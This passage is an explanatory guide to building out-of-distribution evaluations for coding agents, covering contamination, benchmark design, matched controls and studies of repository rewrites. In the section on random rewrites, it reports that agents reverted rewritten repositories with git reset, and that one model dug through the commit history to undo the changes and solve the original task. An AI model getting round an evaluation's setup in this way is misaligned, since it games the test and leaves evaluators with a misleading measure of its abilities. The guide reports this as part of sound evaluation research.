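# Building out-of-distribution test suites for coding agents

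## What out-of-distribution means for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called the scaffold, that gives it context and tools to read files, edit code and run commands. Claude Code and OpenCode are two examples of scaffolds. A developer gives the agent a request in plain English. The agent searches the project, changes some files, usually runs something to check its work, and returns a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove.

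A task is out-of-distribution for a coding agent when its model's training data contains little or nothing like it. Examples would be writing code in a programming language that one bank designed for its own contracts, or working with a build tool used only inside the company that wrote it.

Most published tests of coding agents are repository benchmarks. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) describes the format they share. Each task begins at a base commit, the version of a project just before a known change. The agent receives that code and a written description of what should change. An evaluation harness prepares the task, starts the agent, and grades the outcome by running a set of tests on the patched code. If the tests pass, the task counts as resolved, even though a maintainer of the project might still reject the patch.

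### One task, from issue to tests

SWE-bench is the best known of these benchmarks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues" and developers propose fixes as "pull requests". They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded those that failed to install or showed no change in test results, which left 2,294 tasks.

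One of those tasks comes from Matplotlib, a plotting library. Its `subplots` function draws several charts at once, and the argument `sharey` controls whether they share a vertical axis. A user wrote `plt.subplots(ncols=2, sharey=1)`, expecting 1 to mean "true", but Matplotlib raised an error because 1 was not one of the supported values ("all", "row", "col" and "none"). The code in `gridspec.py` converts true to "all" and false to "none" before checking for a supported value, but it only converts values of Python's Boolean type. The number 1 is an integer, so it skips the conversion and fails the check.

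The reference patch (the known correct change, which many papers call the gold patch) reverses the condition so that anything other than a string gets converted. Claude 2, a 2023 model that the researchers had given the right file, kept the old condition and added "or equal to 1 or equal to 0", which is clumsier but also works.

To grade a patch, the harness resets Matplotlib to the base commit, installs it, adds the tests that came with the human fix, applies the patch and runs the tests. One of them, `test_shared`, is a fail-to-pass test, meaning it fails before the correct change and passes after it. The other 39 passed before the change and must still pass. The patch gets no credit unless all 40 pass. These are called hidden tests because the agent cannot see them while it works. Here they serve as the oracle, the general term for whatever decides whether a solution is correct.

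Jimenez and colleagues picked popular projects because they tend to be better maintained and better tested, which is a sensible way to get trustworthy grades. However, code from popular projects is also the most likely to appear many times in a language model's training data.

### How the work can shift

Let *x* stand for everything the agent receives (the request, the repository, the tools) and *y* for a correct change. Then p(*x*) describes how often each kind of task comes up, and p(*y*|*x*) describes what counts as a correct answer to a given task. A distribution shift is a difference between the tasks a system was trained or tested on and the tasks it meets in use. Because p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) p(*y*|*x*), a shift can come from a change in either factor, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

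In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. For a coding agent, the simplest case is a larger share of work in a rare language such as OCaml. Suppose an agent passes 80% of Python tasks and 30% of OCaml tasks. On a benchmark that is 95% Python and 5% OCaml, it scores 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 30 = 77.5%. At a firm whose work is 40% Python and 60% OCaml, it passes 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50%. The pass rate falls because the mix of languages changed, while the agent and the standards of correctness stayed the same.

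In concept shift, the tasks look the same but the right answers change. For example, Python's `requests` library has a function `get()` that fetches a web page. When the page is missing, it returns an ordinary response marked 404, which the calling code must check. If an in-house library's `get()` raises an exception instead, the same request to "return an empty profile if the user does not exist" needs different code. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, since training can't prepare a model for arbitrary changes in how answers relate to inputs. A coding agent can partly compensate by opening the library and reading what `get()` does. (Strictly, once *x* includes the library's source, *x* has changed too, so the two kinds of shift are no longer clearly distinct.) A task of this sort therefore tests whether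 the agent checks how `get()` behaves or assumes it from the name.

A tool that is absent from the training data poses a different problem. There, p(*x*) is zero for every task that uses the tool, so there is no earlier p(*y*|*x*) to compare with the new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) states formally that common definitions of a change in p(*y*|*x*) fail when test inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs. It instead pairs new inputs with training inputs using optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the least total movement, and compares the answers within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the same approach.

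Test designers do something similar by hand. To measure how much an unfamiliar build tool lowers an agent's performance, they need a version of the same task that uses a build tool the agent knows. This version is a matched control, which is as close as possible to the novel task in everything but the feature under test.

### Arguing for novelty without the training data

Whether a task is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data, which the developers of the leading models do not publish. In *EsoLang-Bench*, a set of programming problems in deliberately strange languages, Sharma and Chopra (2026) accept that any claim that a task is new to a closed model therefore has to rest on proxies that outsiders can observe.

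Sharma and Chopra's own proxy is the number of public GitHub repositories whose owners have tagged them with a language's name. In May 2026, Python had 684,596. Brainfuck, a language of eight one-character commands, had 2,028, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like stage plays, had 11. Many owners never add tags, so the counts are too low, but Sharma and Chopra argue that they are low by the same proportion for every language, which would leave the ratios intact. That assumption would have to be very wrong to affect the comparison between Python and Shakespeare, since Python has about 60,000 times as many repositories. A smaller error might matter a good deal for a language with a fifth of Python's repositories.

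A worse weakness of repository counts is that models also learn about code from other sources. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on questions about particular software projects and found that some answers nearly copied accepted answers on Stack Overflow. Accuracy also fell substantially when the prompt told the models to ignore what they already knew, but this is weaker evidence because such an odd instruction could hurt accuracy for other reasons. Repository counts also don't measure how closely a language resembles ones the model already knows. A company's private language may have no public repositories and still borrow so much from Python that a model reads it easily.

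An issue's creation date is another proxy. Jimenez and colleagues proposed in 2023 that evaluators could keep adding issues created after a model's training date, so that the solutions could not have been in the training data. The date doesn't guarantee this. A developer may keep training a model on newer material after its announced cutoff, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The same bug and its fix may also have appeared on a forum years before anyone filed the issue. Even when the issue is new, the code around it may be ten years old, and the model may have been trained on that code.

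Private provenance, meaning that the code never appeared in public, is the strongest protection against a model having seen the answers, but it is also the hardest to verify. Private code can reach a model developer through the developer's own products, depending on the contract, or through an employee who pasted it somewhere. Running the test on a hosted model also sends the code to the model's host. Private code can also be ordinary. A company's internal website built with Django, a widely used Python web framework, may look like thousands of public ones. The case for novelty is strongest when several proxies support it, as with a private tool that has no public imitators or documentation.

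### Fresh, uncontaminated, difficult, out-of-distribution

People often use these four words as if they meant roughly the same thing. A fresh task is newer than the model's training data. An uncontaminated one is missing from that data, contamination being the presence of a test's tasks or answers in what the model trained on. A difficult task is hard even for someone who knows the language and the tools well. The properties come apart quite easily:

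| Task | Fresh | Uncontaminated | Difficult | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug that a user reported in Django last week | yes | probably | depends on the bug | no |
| A contest-grade algorithm problem, written yesterday, for solution in Python | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A one-line fix from 2014 to a build tool that never left one company | no | probably | no | yes |
| A SWE-bench task from 2019 | no | no | depends on the task | no |

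Experimental evidence supports the last row. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's identifier and a few fragments of its description, but no access to the code. Human experts then judged what the models could recall. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI no longer considers a reliable measure of the strongest models. Every model tested showed clear signs of recalling more than 65% of the tasks, and could produce parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

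People often misjudge the Django row, and the same researchers gathered evidence on it by disguising the repositories. A layer of software between the agent and the project translated names in both directions, so the agent saw a class such as `QuerySet` as `LedgerSuite` everywhere while the original code ran underneath. The researchers also reworded the issues, reordered functions within files and rewrote code near the bug without changing its behaviour. They left the bug and the grading tests unchanged.

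With all disguises applied, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT 5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but the researchers chose its 300 tasks for the strongest signs of leakage, so its result is not comparable with the others. Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository, where searching for a familiar method name led straight to the fault, and 217 actions to reach the same patch in the disguised copy.

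The disguise may lower pass rates simply because bad names, such as `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries, make code harder for anyone to work with. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on 110 issues that postdate GPT-5.4-mini. The pass rate was 17.27% both with and without the disguise, which is evidence against it. But that rate represents only 19 tasks solved by a single model, and the sample is too small to rule out a drop of several percentage points.

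More tellingly, the model needed about 8% more actions on the disguised versions of these fresh issues, and the increase was larger in old, widely used projects. The model apparently already knew the projects, even though the issues were new to it.

### What a familiar score leaves open

Suppose the firm whose work is 40% Python and 60% OCaml has only a Python benchmark, on which the agent scores 80%. The agent's overall pass rate will be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × *a*, where *a* is its unknown pass rate in OCaml. Since *a* can be anything from 0 to 100%, the firm knows only that the agent will resolve between 32% and 92% of the work.

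Even that range assumes that the firm's Python tasks resemble the benchmark's. Shayanfar and colleagues compared five Python benchmarks, containing 2,487 tasks, on how widely the reference patch spreads across the project, how much code it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. Sharma and Chopra's results give an idea of how low *a* can go. The best models solved all 80 of their problems in Python but at most 11.2% in any of the strange languages, some of which are hard by design.

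The alternative is to test the agent directly on novel tasks, one axis at a time. An axis is one way a task can be novel. The gap on each axis is the pass rate on matched controls minus the pass rate on the novel tasks, in percentage points. An agent that passes 70% of the controls and 45% of the novel tasks has a gap of 25 points.

Six axes cover much of the difference between commercial code and the public benchmarks. The first is the programming language, which may have little or no public code. The second is the build tools and environment, which matter because an agent that cannot compile or run a project cannot check its work. The third is repository size. SWE-bench projects average 438,000 lines of non-test code, while some companies keep many millions of lines in one repository. The fourth is a lack of tests, which leaves an agent with no ready signal that a change worked. The SWE-bench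 selection rules exclude such code. The fifth is security, since a patch can fulfill a request exactly and still introduce a vulnerability. The sixth is concurrency. Concurrent code runs several operations at once, so a wrong patch may fail a test only once in a hundred runs.

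## Describing the intended work and choosing what to test

The work the agent will do determines which of these six axes belong in a test. For example, an invented company called Halden Freight sells software for planning shipments. Its developers write pricing rules in Tarn, a configuration language used only inside the company. They build everything with a tool that few other companies use, and they keep all their code in one repository of five million lines. Halden wants to choose a coding agent, but no public benchmark includes Tarn.

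### Starting from completed changes

The company's version history is the easiest place to see what its developers do. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest collecting completed changes from the repositories where the agent will work. For each change, the team keeps the original request, the base commit, the accepted patch, the tests and a note of what the developer knew at the start. Some changes will have no written request or no tests. They should stay on the list with the missing parts marked, because silently dropping them could make the evaluation easier than the real work.

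A written request can also leave out most of the job. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent about a month with each of seven companies and turned the companies' work into 94 tasks for agents, 11 of them in software engineering. One firm that handles clinical trial data first described its need as "converting Word documents to JSON". In meetings, the researchers learned that the job also included identifying the phases of a trial, extracting the rules that trigger each step, matching them to form fields and checking the constraints. Halden might learn in the same way that "update the Rotterdam surcharge" means editing a Tarn file, regenerating the Python code that reads it and rebuilding two services.

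Suppose Halden collects 400 changes from the past year. It now needs a way to compare them with the tasks in public benchmarks.

### The shape of a change

Shayanfar and colleagues describe each change with seven numbers, which they call its Spread-Novelty-Centrality profile. They calculate all seven from the reference patch and the repository around it.

Two of the numbers measure spread. Normalised entropy shows how evenly the changed lines fall across files. For a patch that touches *n* files, with a share *p*ₖ of the changed lines in file *k*, it is

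*H* = −(1 / log₂ *n*) × Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The result is 1 when every file has the same number of changed lines, and a patch to a single file gets 0 by definition. Radius measures how much of the directory tree the patch reaches:

*R* = (directories on the paths to the changed files) / (all directories in the repository)

Novelty is a single number, the added lines divided by all added and removed lines.

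The other four measure centrality, or how closely the rest of the project is connected to the affected code. Fan-in is the share of the repository's import links that lead to the changed modules, and fan-out is the share that start from them. Churn is the share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched any of the changed files. Mass combines each function's length with the number of separate paths through it, then takes the changed functions' share of the total.

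For example, one of Halden's Python side projects has 60 directories. A small patch to it changes 30 lines in `pricing/rates/fuel.py` (22 added, 8 removed) and 10 lines in `pricing/api/quote.py` (6 added, 4 removed).

| Indicator | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) / log₂ 2 | 0.81 |
| Radius | `pricing`, `pricing/rates` and `pricing/api`, out of 60 directories | 0.05 |
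| Novelty | 28 added lines out of 40 changed | 0.70 |
| Fan-in | 15 of 500 import links lead to the two files | 0.03 |
| Fan-out | 10 of 500 import links start from them | 0.02 |
| Churn | 18 of 200 recent commits touched at least one of them | 0.09 |
| Mass | 90 of the project's total of 6,000 | 0.015 |

Two equally edited files and ten equally edited files both have an entropy of 1, so the number of files has to appear beside the entropy. Radius shrinks as a repository grows. A patch that reaches three directories out of 30,000 has a radius of 0.0001, 500 times smaller than in the table, although the edit may be the same. Fan-in, fan-out and mass are also shares of the whole repository. If Halden compared its main repository with SWE-bench on these ratios alone, its changes would look tiny, so it should also compare counts of files, lines and directories.

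Halden can calculate entropy, radius, novelty and churn for Tarn straight away, because they need only the patch, the directory tree and the commit history. The other three need a program that recognises imports and functions, and Shayanfar and colleagues worked only with Python.

### What the profiles show about existing benchmarks

Two benchmarks with the same label can contain different work. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mostly of bug fixes, yet Shayanfar and colleagues found that they differed in spread, novelty and centrality. The other three benchmarks contain mostly new features, and some of the differences among them come from how they were built. FeatBench includes only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench tasks require the agent to restore working code that was deleted from a project, so nearly all the changed lines in the reference patches are additions.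 A team that mostly adjusts existing functions would learn more from FeatBench.

Shayanfar and colleagues then ran six agents on all 2,487 tasks, for a total of 14,922 runs. Three agents used Claude models in Claude Code and three used Qwen models in Qwen Code. For all six, resolved runs tended to involve changes with lower spread and centrality. The association, measured by Cramér's V (0 for none, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 and was strongest for entropy in every agent.

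These associations are modest, and the analysis did not adjust for a task's benchmark or repository. More than half the tasks came from one benchmark, FEA-Bench. Still, the associations give Halden a reason to choose matched controls that are similar in shape to the novel tasks. If its Tarn tasks each touched six files and its Python controls touched one, part of the gap in results could come from the number of files.

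The wording of the request matters too. On the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved, its patches tended to be larger than the reference patches on FeatBench, whose requests give no hints about the implementation. They were close to the reference size on FEA-Bench, which supplies the names, inputs and descriptions of the functions to write. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the hints may not be the cause. Halden's safest course is to include as much detail in each request as its developers normally would.

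The label "novelty" is easy to misread here because the measure doesn't reflect what the model saw in training. A Python patch that adds ten lines of comments has a novelty of 1, while a Tarn patch that replaces ten lines with ten others has a novelty of 0.5. The other six measures don't reflect training data either, so Halden has to add its own columns to the list of 400 changes for the language, the build steps, whether tests exist, and whether the code is concurrent or security-sensitive.

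### Sampling what people ask agents to do

Past code changes show what developers did themselves, but developers may ask an agent for different work. A company that already uses a coding agent can look at the requests directly. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) examined requests at Meta, where developers often used internal names without explaining them.

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) developed a way to turn such requests into a benchmark with a similar mix of work. They sampled 20,000 anonymised sessions from June and July 2026, about the same number from each day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out 14,603 that concerned code. It labelled each by task type and technical domain (each at a broad and a fine level), the setting in which the user would apply the result, and the user's role, with 171 categories in all.

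The researchers then gave each category a quota in a set of 300 candidates, so a category with 14% of the coding sessions would get 42 places. A program added one session at a time, choosing the one whose labels filled the largest shortfalls. In this example, the category's label would add 0.5 to a session's score when 21 of the 42 places were filled, and nothing when all 42 were filled.

This reproduced the mix of work closely. Bug fixes made up 13.8% of the coding sessions with a task-type label and 13.9% of the candidates with one, compared with 67.4% of 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench. When tasks were sorted by the setting in which the user would apply the result, about 2% of the candidates would have had to change category to match real use exactly, compared with 57% of the SWE-bench tasks. However, only 7,590 of the 14,603 coding sessions had a task-type label. Requests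 that combined several aims or didn't fit a category could go unlabelled, and these may well include some of the more unusual work.

Next, a language model voted five times on whether to keep each candidate, and people reviewed the close votes. After removing duplicates and applying the quotas again, Shi and colleagues had 129 tasks. They excluded requests that involved only setup, needed private files missing from the record, or depended on internal platforms or on services that require a login.

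Those rules make sense for tasks that have to run on someone else's computer, but at Halden they could remove much of the work that is hardest for an agent. They might exclude a request to repair the build as setup, or a pricing change because it depends on an internal server. The published comparison with real use covers the 300 candidates, not the final 129, so outsiders can't tell how much the exclusions changed the mix of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions more generally that tasks built from one organisation's sessions may not represent all of that organisation's work, or the work of another organisation.

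Proportional quotas also produce few examples of rare tasks. If 5% of Halden's changes involve concurrent code, a proportional sample of 129 would contain about six such changes, too few to draw firm conclusions about that axis.

### Rebuilding the project and replaying the session

A session record contains the agent's commands and their results, but not a complete copy of the project, so Shi and colleagues had language-model agents rebuild the project. The agents restored whatever file contents the record showed, wrote plausible contents for missing parts that the task needed, and downloaded public datasets. Files that seemed irrelevant could stay empty. The order of events helped determine which software was installed at the start. This included any package that worked before anyone installed it, but not packages that the user's agent installed partway through.

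To check the result, they ran the recorded commands again in the same order. Another agent scored how closely each new result matched the old one, from 0 to 1, and the average is the replay score. If nine of ten commands give identical results and the tenth scores 0.2, the replay score is 0.92. Low scores indicated missing files or packages, which the agents fixed before trying again, typically for up to three attempts.

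Shi and colleagues measured how well this worked on calibration cases, not on the finished benchmark. Human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt sets of files, or 82.6%. Of 143 software environments, 132 received a replay score. The average score was 0.9175, and 119 environments scored at least 0.8. Ten of the 11 without a score needed platforms or hardware that the researchers could not support. Counting all 11 as failures lowers the share that reached 0.8 from 90% to 83%, and the lower figure is more relevant to a company with unusual tools.

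Another limit of a high replay score is that it covers only the commands the original agent ran. A different agent may open a file that the first one ignored and find that it is empty or contains code that a language model made up. Even after human checks, Shi and colleagues occasionally found tasks with core files missing. If its old code still builds, Halden can avoid most of these problems because it has the real files in its version history.

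### Choosing axes and levels

The shares below come from Halden's additional columns. Some changes belong in more than one row. "Near" and "far" are two levels of unfamiliarity, based on how closely the work resembles public code.

| Axis | Share of the 400 changes | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 24% | Tarn that looks like YAML, a common configuration format | Tarn's own rules for combining prices from several files |
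| Build tools and environment | 15% | Adding a library to an existing build file | Writing a new kind of build step |
| Repository size | 18% | Related code in two neighbouring components | Related code scattered across the repository |
| Missing tests | 35% | Similar code nearby has tests | The whole component has none |
| Security | 7% | Login checks that use a public library | Halden's own permission system |
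| Concurrency | 5% | Ordinary locks | Halden's own job scheduler |

Frequency is a good reason to include an axis, but the harm from a mistake can matter more. Only 7% of the changes are security-sensitive, yet one bad patch could expose every customer's prices. It also matters whether the result could change a decision. If Halden had already ruled out letting an agent touch its permission system, Halden would learn nothing useful from testing the agent there.

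Using two levels makes it more likely that the test will distinguish better agents from worse ones. If Halden used only the strangest Tarn, every agent might fail nearly every task, as happened with the strange languages that Sharma and Chopra tested. If it used only Tarn that looks like YAML, every agent might pass. A gap that grows from near to far tasks would also fit the idea that unfamiliarity causes the failures, although far tasks are often harder in other ways and need their own controls. Halden should assign the levels before it runs any agent, so that nobody can relabel a task after seeing which agents failed it.

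However, using two levels halves the number of tasks at each level. A company with a small budget might do better with a single level that resembles its typical work.

### One axis at a time, or several together

Testing one axis at a time makes a gap easier to explain. If an agent passes 80% of the controls and 60% of the Tarn tasks, and the two sets differ only in language, then Tarn is the likely cause of the 20-point gap. The company could then write better documentation for Tarn. If the Tarn tasks also used the unusual build tool, the company would not know which of the two to work on.

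Real work often combines them, though, and the effects may not add up. Suppose the build tool alone also lowers the pass rate from 80% to 60%. If the two losses added up, the agent would pass 40% of tasks that involved both. But it might pass only 15% if it makes more mistakes in Tarn and can no longer catch them by building the project, or 50% if many of the same tasks fail for either reason.

Testing every combination would take a lot of work. Six axes, each either familiar or unfamiliar, give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 20 for each would make 1,280 tasks.

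Isolating an axis also has a drawback, because it can remove a task's real difficulty. To test Tarn alone, Halden would have to move some Tarn files into a small project with a familiar build tool, where some tasks would no longer require, for example, finding a distant file that overrides the price. Lu and colleagues faced a similar choice with their clinical partner over whether to have agents build the complete trial forms or only calculate the dates on which visits could take place. They settled such questions with the company's staff by looking for a part that could stand alone and still mean something to a professional.

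Halden begins with one axis at a time. Its pilot has 20 pairs on each of the six axes, and each pair is a novel task and its matched control, for a total of 20 × 2 × 6 = 240 tasks. On every axis, ten pairs are near and ten are far. The numbers are equal even though the shares in the table are not, because the pilot is meant to measure each gap separately. Halden can weight the results by its workload afterwards. Twenty pairs per axis may only be enough to reveal large gaps.

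If the pilot shows large gaps on both language and build tools, Halden's next step is to build a smaller set of tasks that combine the two, taken from its 400 changes and simplified as little as possible.

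## Telling unfamiliarity apart from difficulty

Suppose a coding agent passes only 10 of Halden's 20 Tarn tasks. The unfamiliar language may be the reason, but the tasks may also be hard even for developers who have written Tarn for years. Some may be impossible because the hidden tests check for something left out of the request.

Impossible tasks turn up even in benchmarks that people have screened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In one task, from the Python code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that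 solves the problem but gives the function another name fails.

Faults like this can lower scores more on unfamiliar code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning dated the parameter to around Django 4.1, so the model apparently knew the name from training. No model could have learned the name of a new option in Tarn that way. Such a fault could lower an agent's score on private code but not on public code, and the difference would look just like an effect of the language.

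### Matched controls and the gap

Halden can separate some of these causes by giving the agent a matched control for every novel task. If a Tarn task is to add a surcharge for refrigerated containers, the control could be to add the same surcharge in Python, in a project of similar size, with an equally detailed request and tests that check the same prices. If the two versions are equally hard for someone who knows both languages, the difference in the agent's performance measures the effect of unfamiliarity.

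Here is how 20 such pairs might turn out:

| | Passes the Tarn task | Fails the Tarn task |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the control** | 9 | 7 |
| **Fails the control** | 1 | 3 |

The agent passes 16 of the 20 controls (80%) and 10 of the 20 Tarn tasks (50%), a gap of 30 points. Pairs with the same result don't affect the gap. The agent passes only the control in 7 pairs and only the Tarn task in 1, which gives (7 − 1) / 20 = 30%. With so few pairs, the confidence interval around that figure would be wide.

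Halden should check the three pairs in which the agent failed both versions. If nobody could pass them, they make the gap look smaller than it is, and removing them would raise it to 6 / 17, or 35 points. But Halden should remove a pair only if a developer finds a fault in it, since an agent can also fail both versions of a good task.

### Comparing the agent with people

The Tarn and Python versions of a task never match exactly in difficulty. A Tarn rule that combines prices from three files may be harder to follow than its Python equivalent, even for an expert. Halden can estimate the difference by giving both versions to experienced developers, with the same documentation the agent gets.

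Suppose the agent passes 90% of the controls and 50% of the novel tasks, while the developers pass 85% and 75%. The agent falls by 40 points and the developers fall by 10, so 30 of the agent's 40 points exceed the developers' fall:

(90 − 50) − (85 − 75) = 30

The meaning of the 30 points depends on the developers' experience with Tarn. If they have used it for years, their 10-point fall mostly reflects how much harder the Tarn tasks are, and the other 30 points are an estimate of how much unfamiliarity lowers the agent's score. If they are good programmers who have never seen Tarn, part of their fall also comes from unfamiliarity, so subtracting their fall from the agent's removes some of the effect that Halden wants to measure. The 30 points would then show how much worse the agent copes with a new language than a human newcomer does, which may be the more useful comparison if Halden's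 alternative is to hire someone.

The calculation also assumes that whatever makes the Tarn tasks harder lowers people's and agents' scores by the same number of points. That is doubtful when their starting scores are far apart. If an agent fell from 95% to 85% and the developers from 60% to 45%, the developers would have lost more points. But the agent's failure rate would have tripled, from 5% to 15%, while the developers' would have risen by less than half, from 40% to 55%. In the example above, the agent does worse by either measure, since its failure rate rises from 10% to 50% and the developers' from 15% to 25%.

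An agent can start each task with no record of the other, but a developer who has just solved the control will remember the answer when attempting the Tarn version. Each developer should therefore see only one version of each pair, with half getting the control and half the novel task. Developers also need similar tools and a realistic amount of time.

### Three ways to make a pair

Translation keeps the problem and changes the language, as in the surcharge example. The same list of shipments and expected prices can grade both versions. Sharma and Chopra's Python controls are translations. The main weakness is that the same problem can take more work in one language than in another. A calculation that takes one line with a Python library might take 30 in Tarn, which is more work even for someone who knows Tarn well.

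For build tools and repository size, Halden can keep the language the same and test the same change in another setting. It could ask the agent to add a library to a service built with the company's unusual tool, and then to a copy of the service built with Gradle, a common one. But a new setting tends to differ in other ways too. If the unusual tool takes ten minutes to build the service and Gradle takes one, an agent with an hour to work gets far fewer chances to correct its mistakes with the unusual tool.

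The closest match between a familiar and an unfamiliar task comes from rewriting the code around a bug without changing what the code does. The original repository is the control, and the request, the bug and the hidden tests stay the same. This method only tests unfamiliar code in a familiar language, so Halden can't use it to predict how an agent will handle Tarn.

### Random rewrites in *A Jagged Frontier*

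Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rewrites affect coding agents in *A Jagged Frontier*. They wrote 14 transformations for Python code. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and reversing its condition, or replacing a local variable's name with a synonym. Others add clutter, such as a block that can never run. Two add decoys, which are unused strings or methods containing words from the issue, so that an agent searching for those words finds the wrong places.

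To check that the transformations were harmless, the researchers applied each one everywhere it would fit in three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before. They did not repeat the check on each rewritten repository, and tests can miss behaviour changes they don't cover.

The experiment used 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the newer SWE-bench Pro. For each task, a program made 20 variants of the repository, each with three randomly chosen transformations. The files that the reference patch changes were always eligible for rewriting. Each agent attempted the original 20 times and each variant once. Running four models in two scaffolds on two benchmarks gave 16 configurations.

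Running each variant only once may look careless, but it makes the best use of a fixed number of runs. With *R* runs in total and *K* runs on each variant, the variance of the average pass rate is

(*K*σ² + ν) / *R*

where σ² is how much the chance of passing varies from one variant to another, and ν is the average randomness of a run on a given variant. Take *R* = 20, σ² = 0.02 and ν = 0.18. Twenty variants run once each give a variance of 0.010, or a standard error of 10 points. Four variants run five times each give 0.014, or about 12 points. The price is that nobody can tell which variants were the hard ones.

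Pass rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the fall was statistically significant in six. If the rewrites had no effect, we would expect fewer than one statistically significant fall by chance. The largest mean drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model only a command line. The same model in the same scaffold lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.6-27B lost only 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent but 5.5 in OpenCode, which has separate tools for searching and editing. So Halden should test agents in the scaffold it plans to use.

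On SWE-bench Verified, rewrites also raised the cost of runs that resolved the issue, by 4.0% to 22.9% across all eight configurations. An evaluation that counts only passes would not measure this increase.

The average drops varied widely by task, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop. However, only 14 of the 432 task-configuration combinations showed a statistically significant change in either direction, which is no more than chance might produce, so the result for any single task is weak evidence. The significance tests also account only for randomness between runs, not for the choice of tasks. Mahmud and colleagues picked tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, so scores had much more room to fall than to rise.

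When a variant contained too many decoys, the agents often noticed that something was wrong and restored the original repository, for instance with `git reset`. The researchers then limited each decoy transformation to ten files, excluding those that the reference patch changes. Even then, MiniMax M2.5 looked through one project's history, found that the latest commit had added the strange code, and went back to the previous version. An agent that does this is solving the original task, so its result doesn't measure performance on the rewritten code, and the measured drop is too small. Evaluators could remove the original code from the project's history, but agents would then lose information that developers normally have. Evaluators can at least count how often agents revert the changes.

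### Does a drop show memorisation?

One could argue that an agent that does worse on the rewritten program must have been relying on its memory of the original. On this argument, the task is no harder because the program still does the same things, contains the same bug and is checked by the same tests.

A rewritten program can pass the same tests and still make the task harder, because tests don't measure how much work a program takes to understand. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote SWE-bench Verified repositories to make agents search further. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, moved constants into separate data files, and renamed the file that needed fixing while placing near-copies of it nearby. The programs behaved the same, but the average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.80% to 49.78%, and the average number of files they opened rose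 from 4.77 to 13.24. A developer who had never seen the project would also have to open more files, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the lower pass rate. Li and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness in reasoning across files.

Clutter can cause failures too. Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely, most of them chosen because something unusual had happened. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by decoy strings containing it. In another, Kimi K2.5 attributed a failing test to a string that the rewrite had split in two, concluded that it hadn't caused the failure itself, and submitted an incorrect patch.

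In the disguised repositories built by Chen and colleagues, agents used more than 80% of their extra actions to find and understand code, and less than 20% to edit and test it. That could mean the agents could no longer use their memory of the original code to find the bug, or just that the new names described the code poorly.

Repeating the rewrite on tasks too new for the model to have seen can distinguish between these explanations, but only if the model solves enough of those tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's unchanged score on new issues is inconclusive because a loss proportional to the one on older tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could easily mask.

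A further check would be whether a model's performance drops most on the tasks it has memorized best. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by running Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on the 200 tasks they left out as well as the 300 with the strongest signs of leakage.

Even if memory explains a drop, it may be memory of the project rather than of the answer. If a model has learned where to find Django's database code, that advantage will also help a company using Django, but it won't help Halden with Tarn.

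### Probing memory directly

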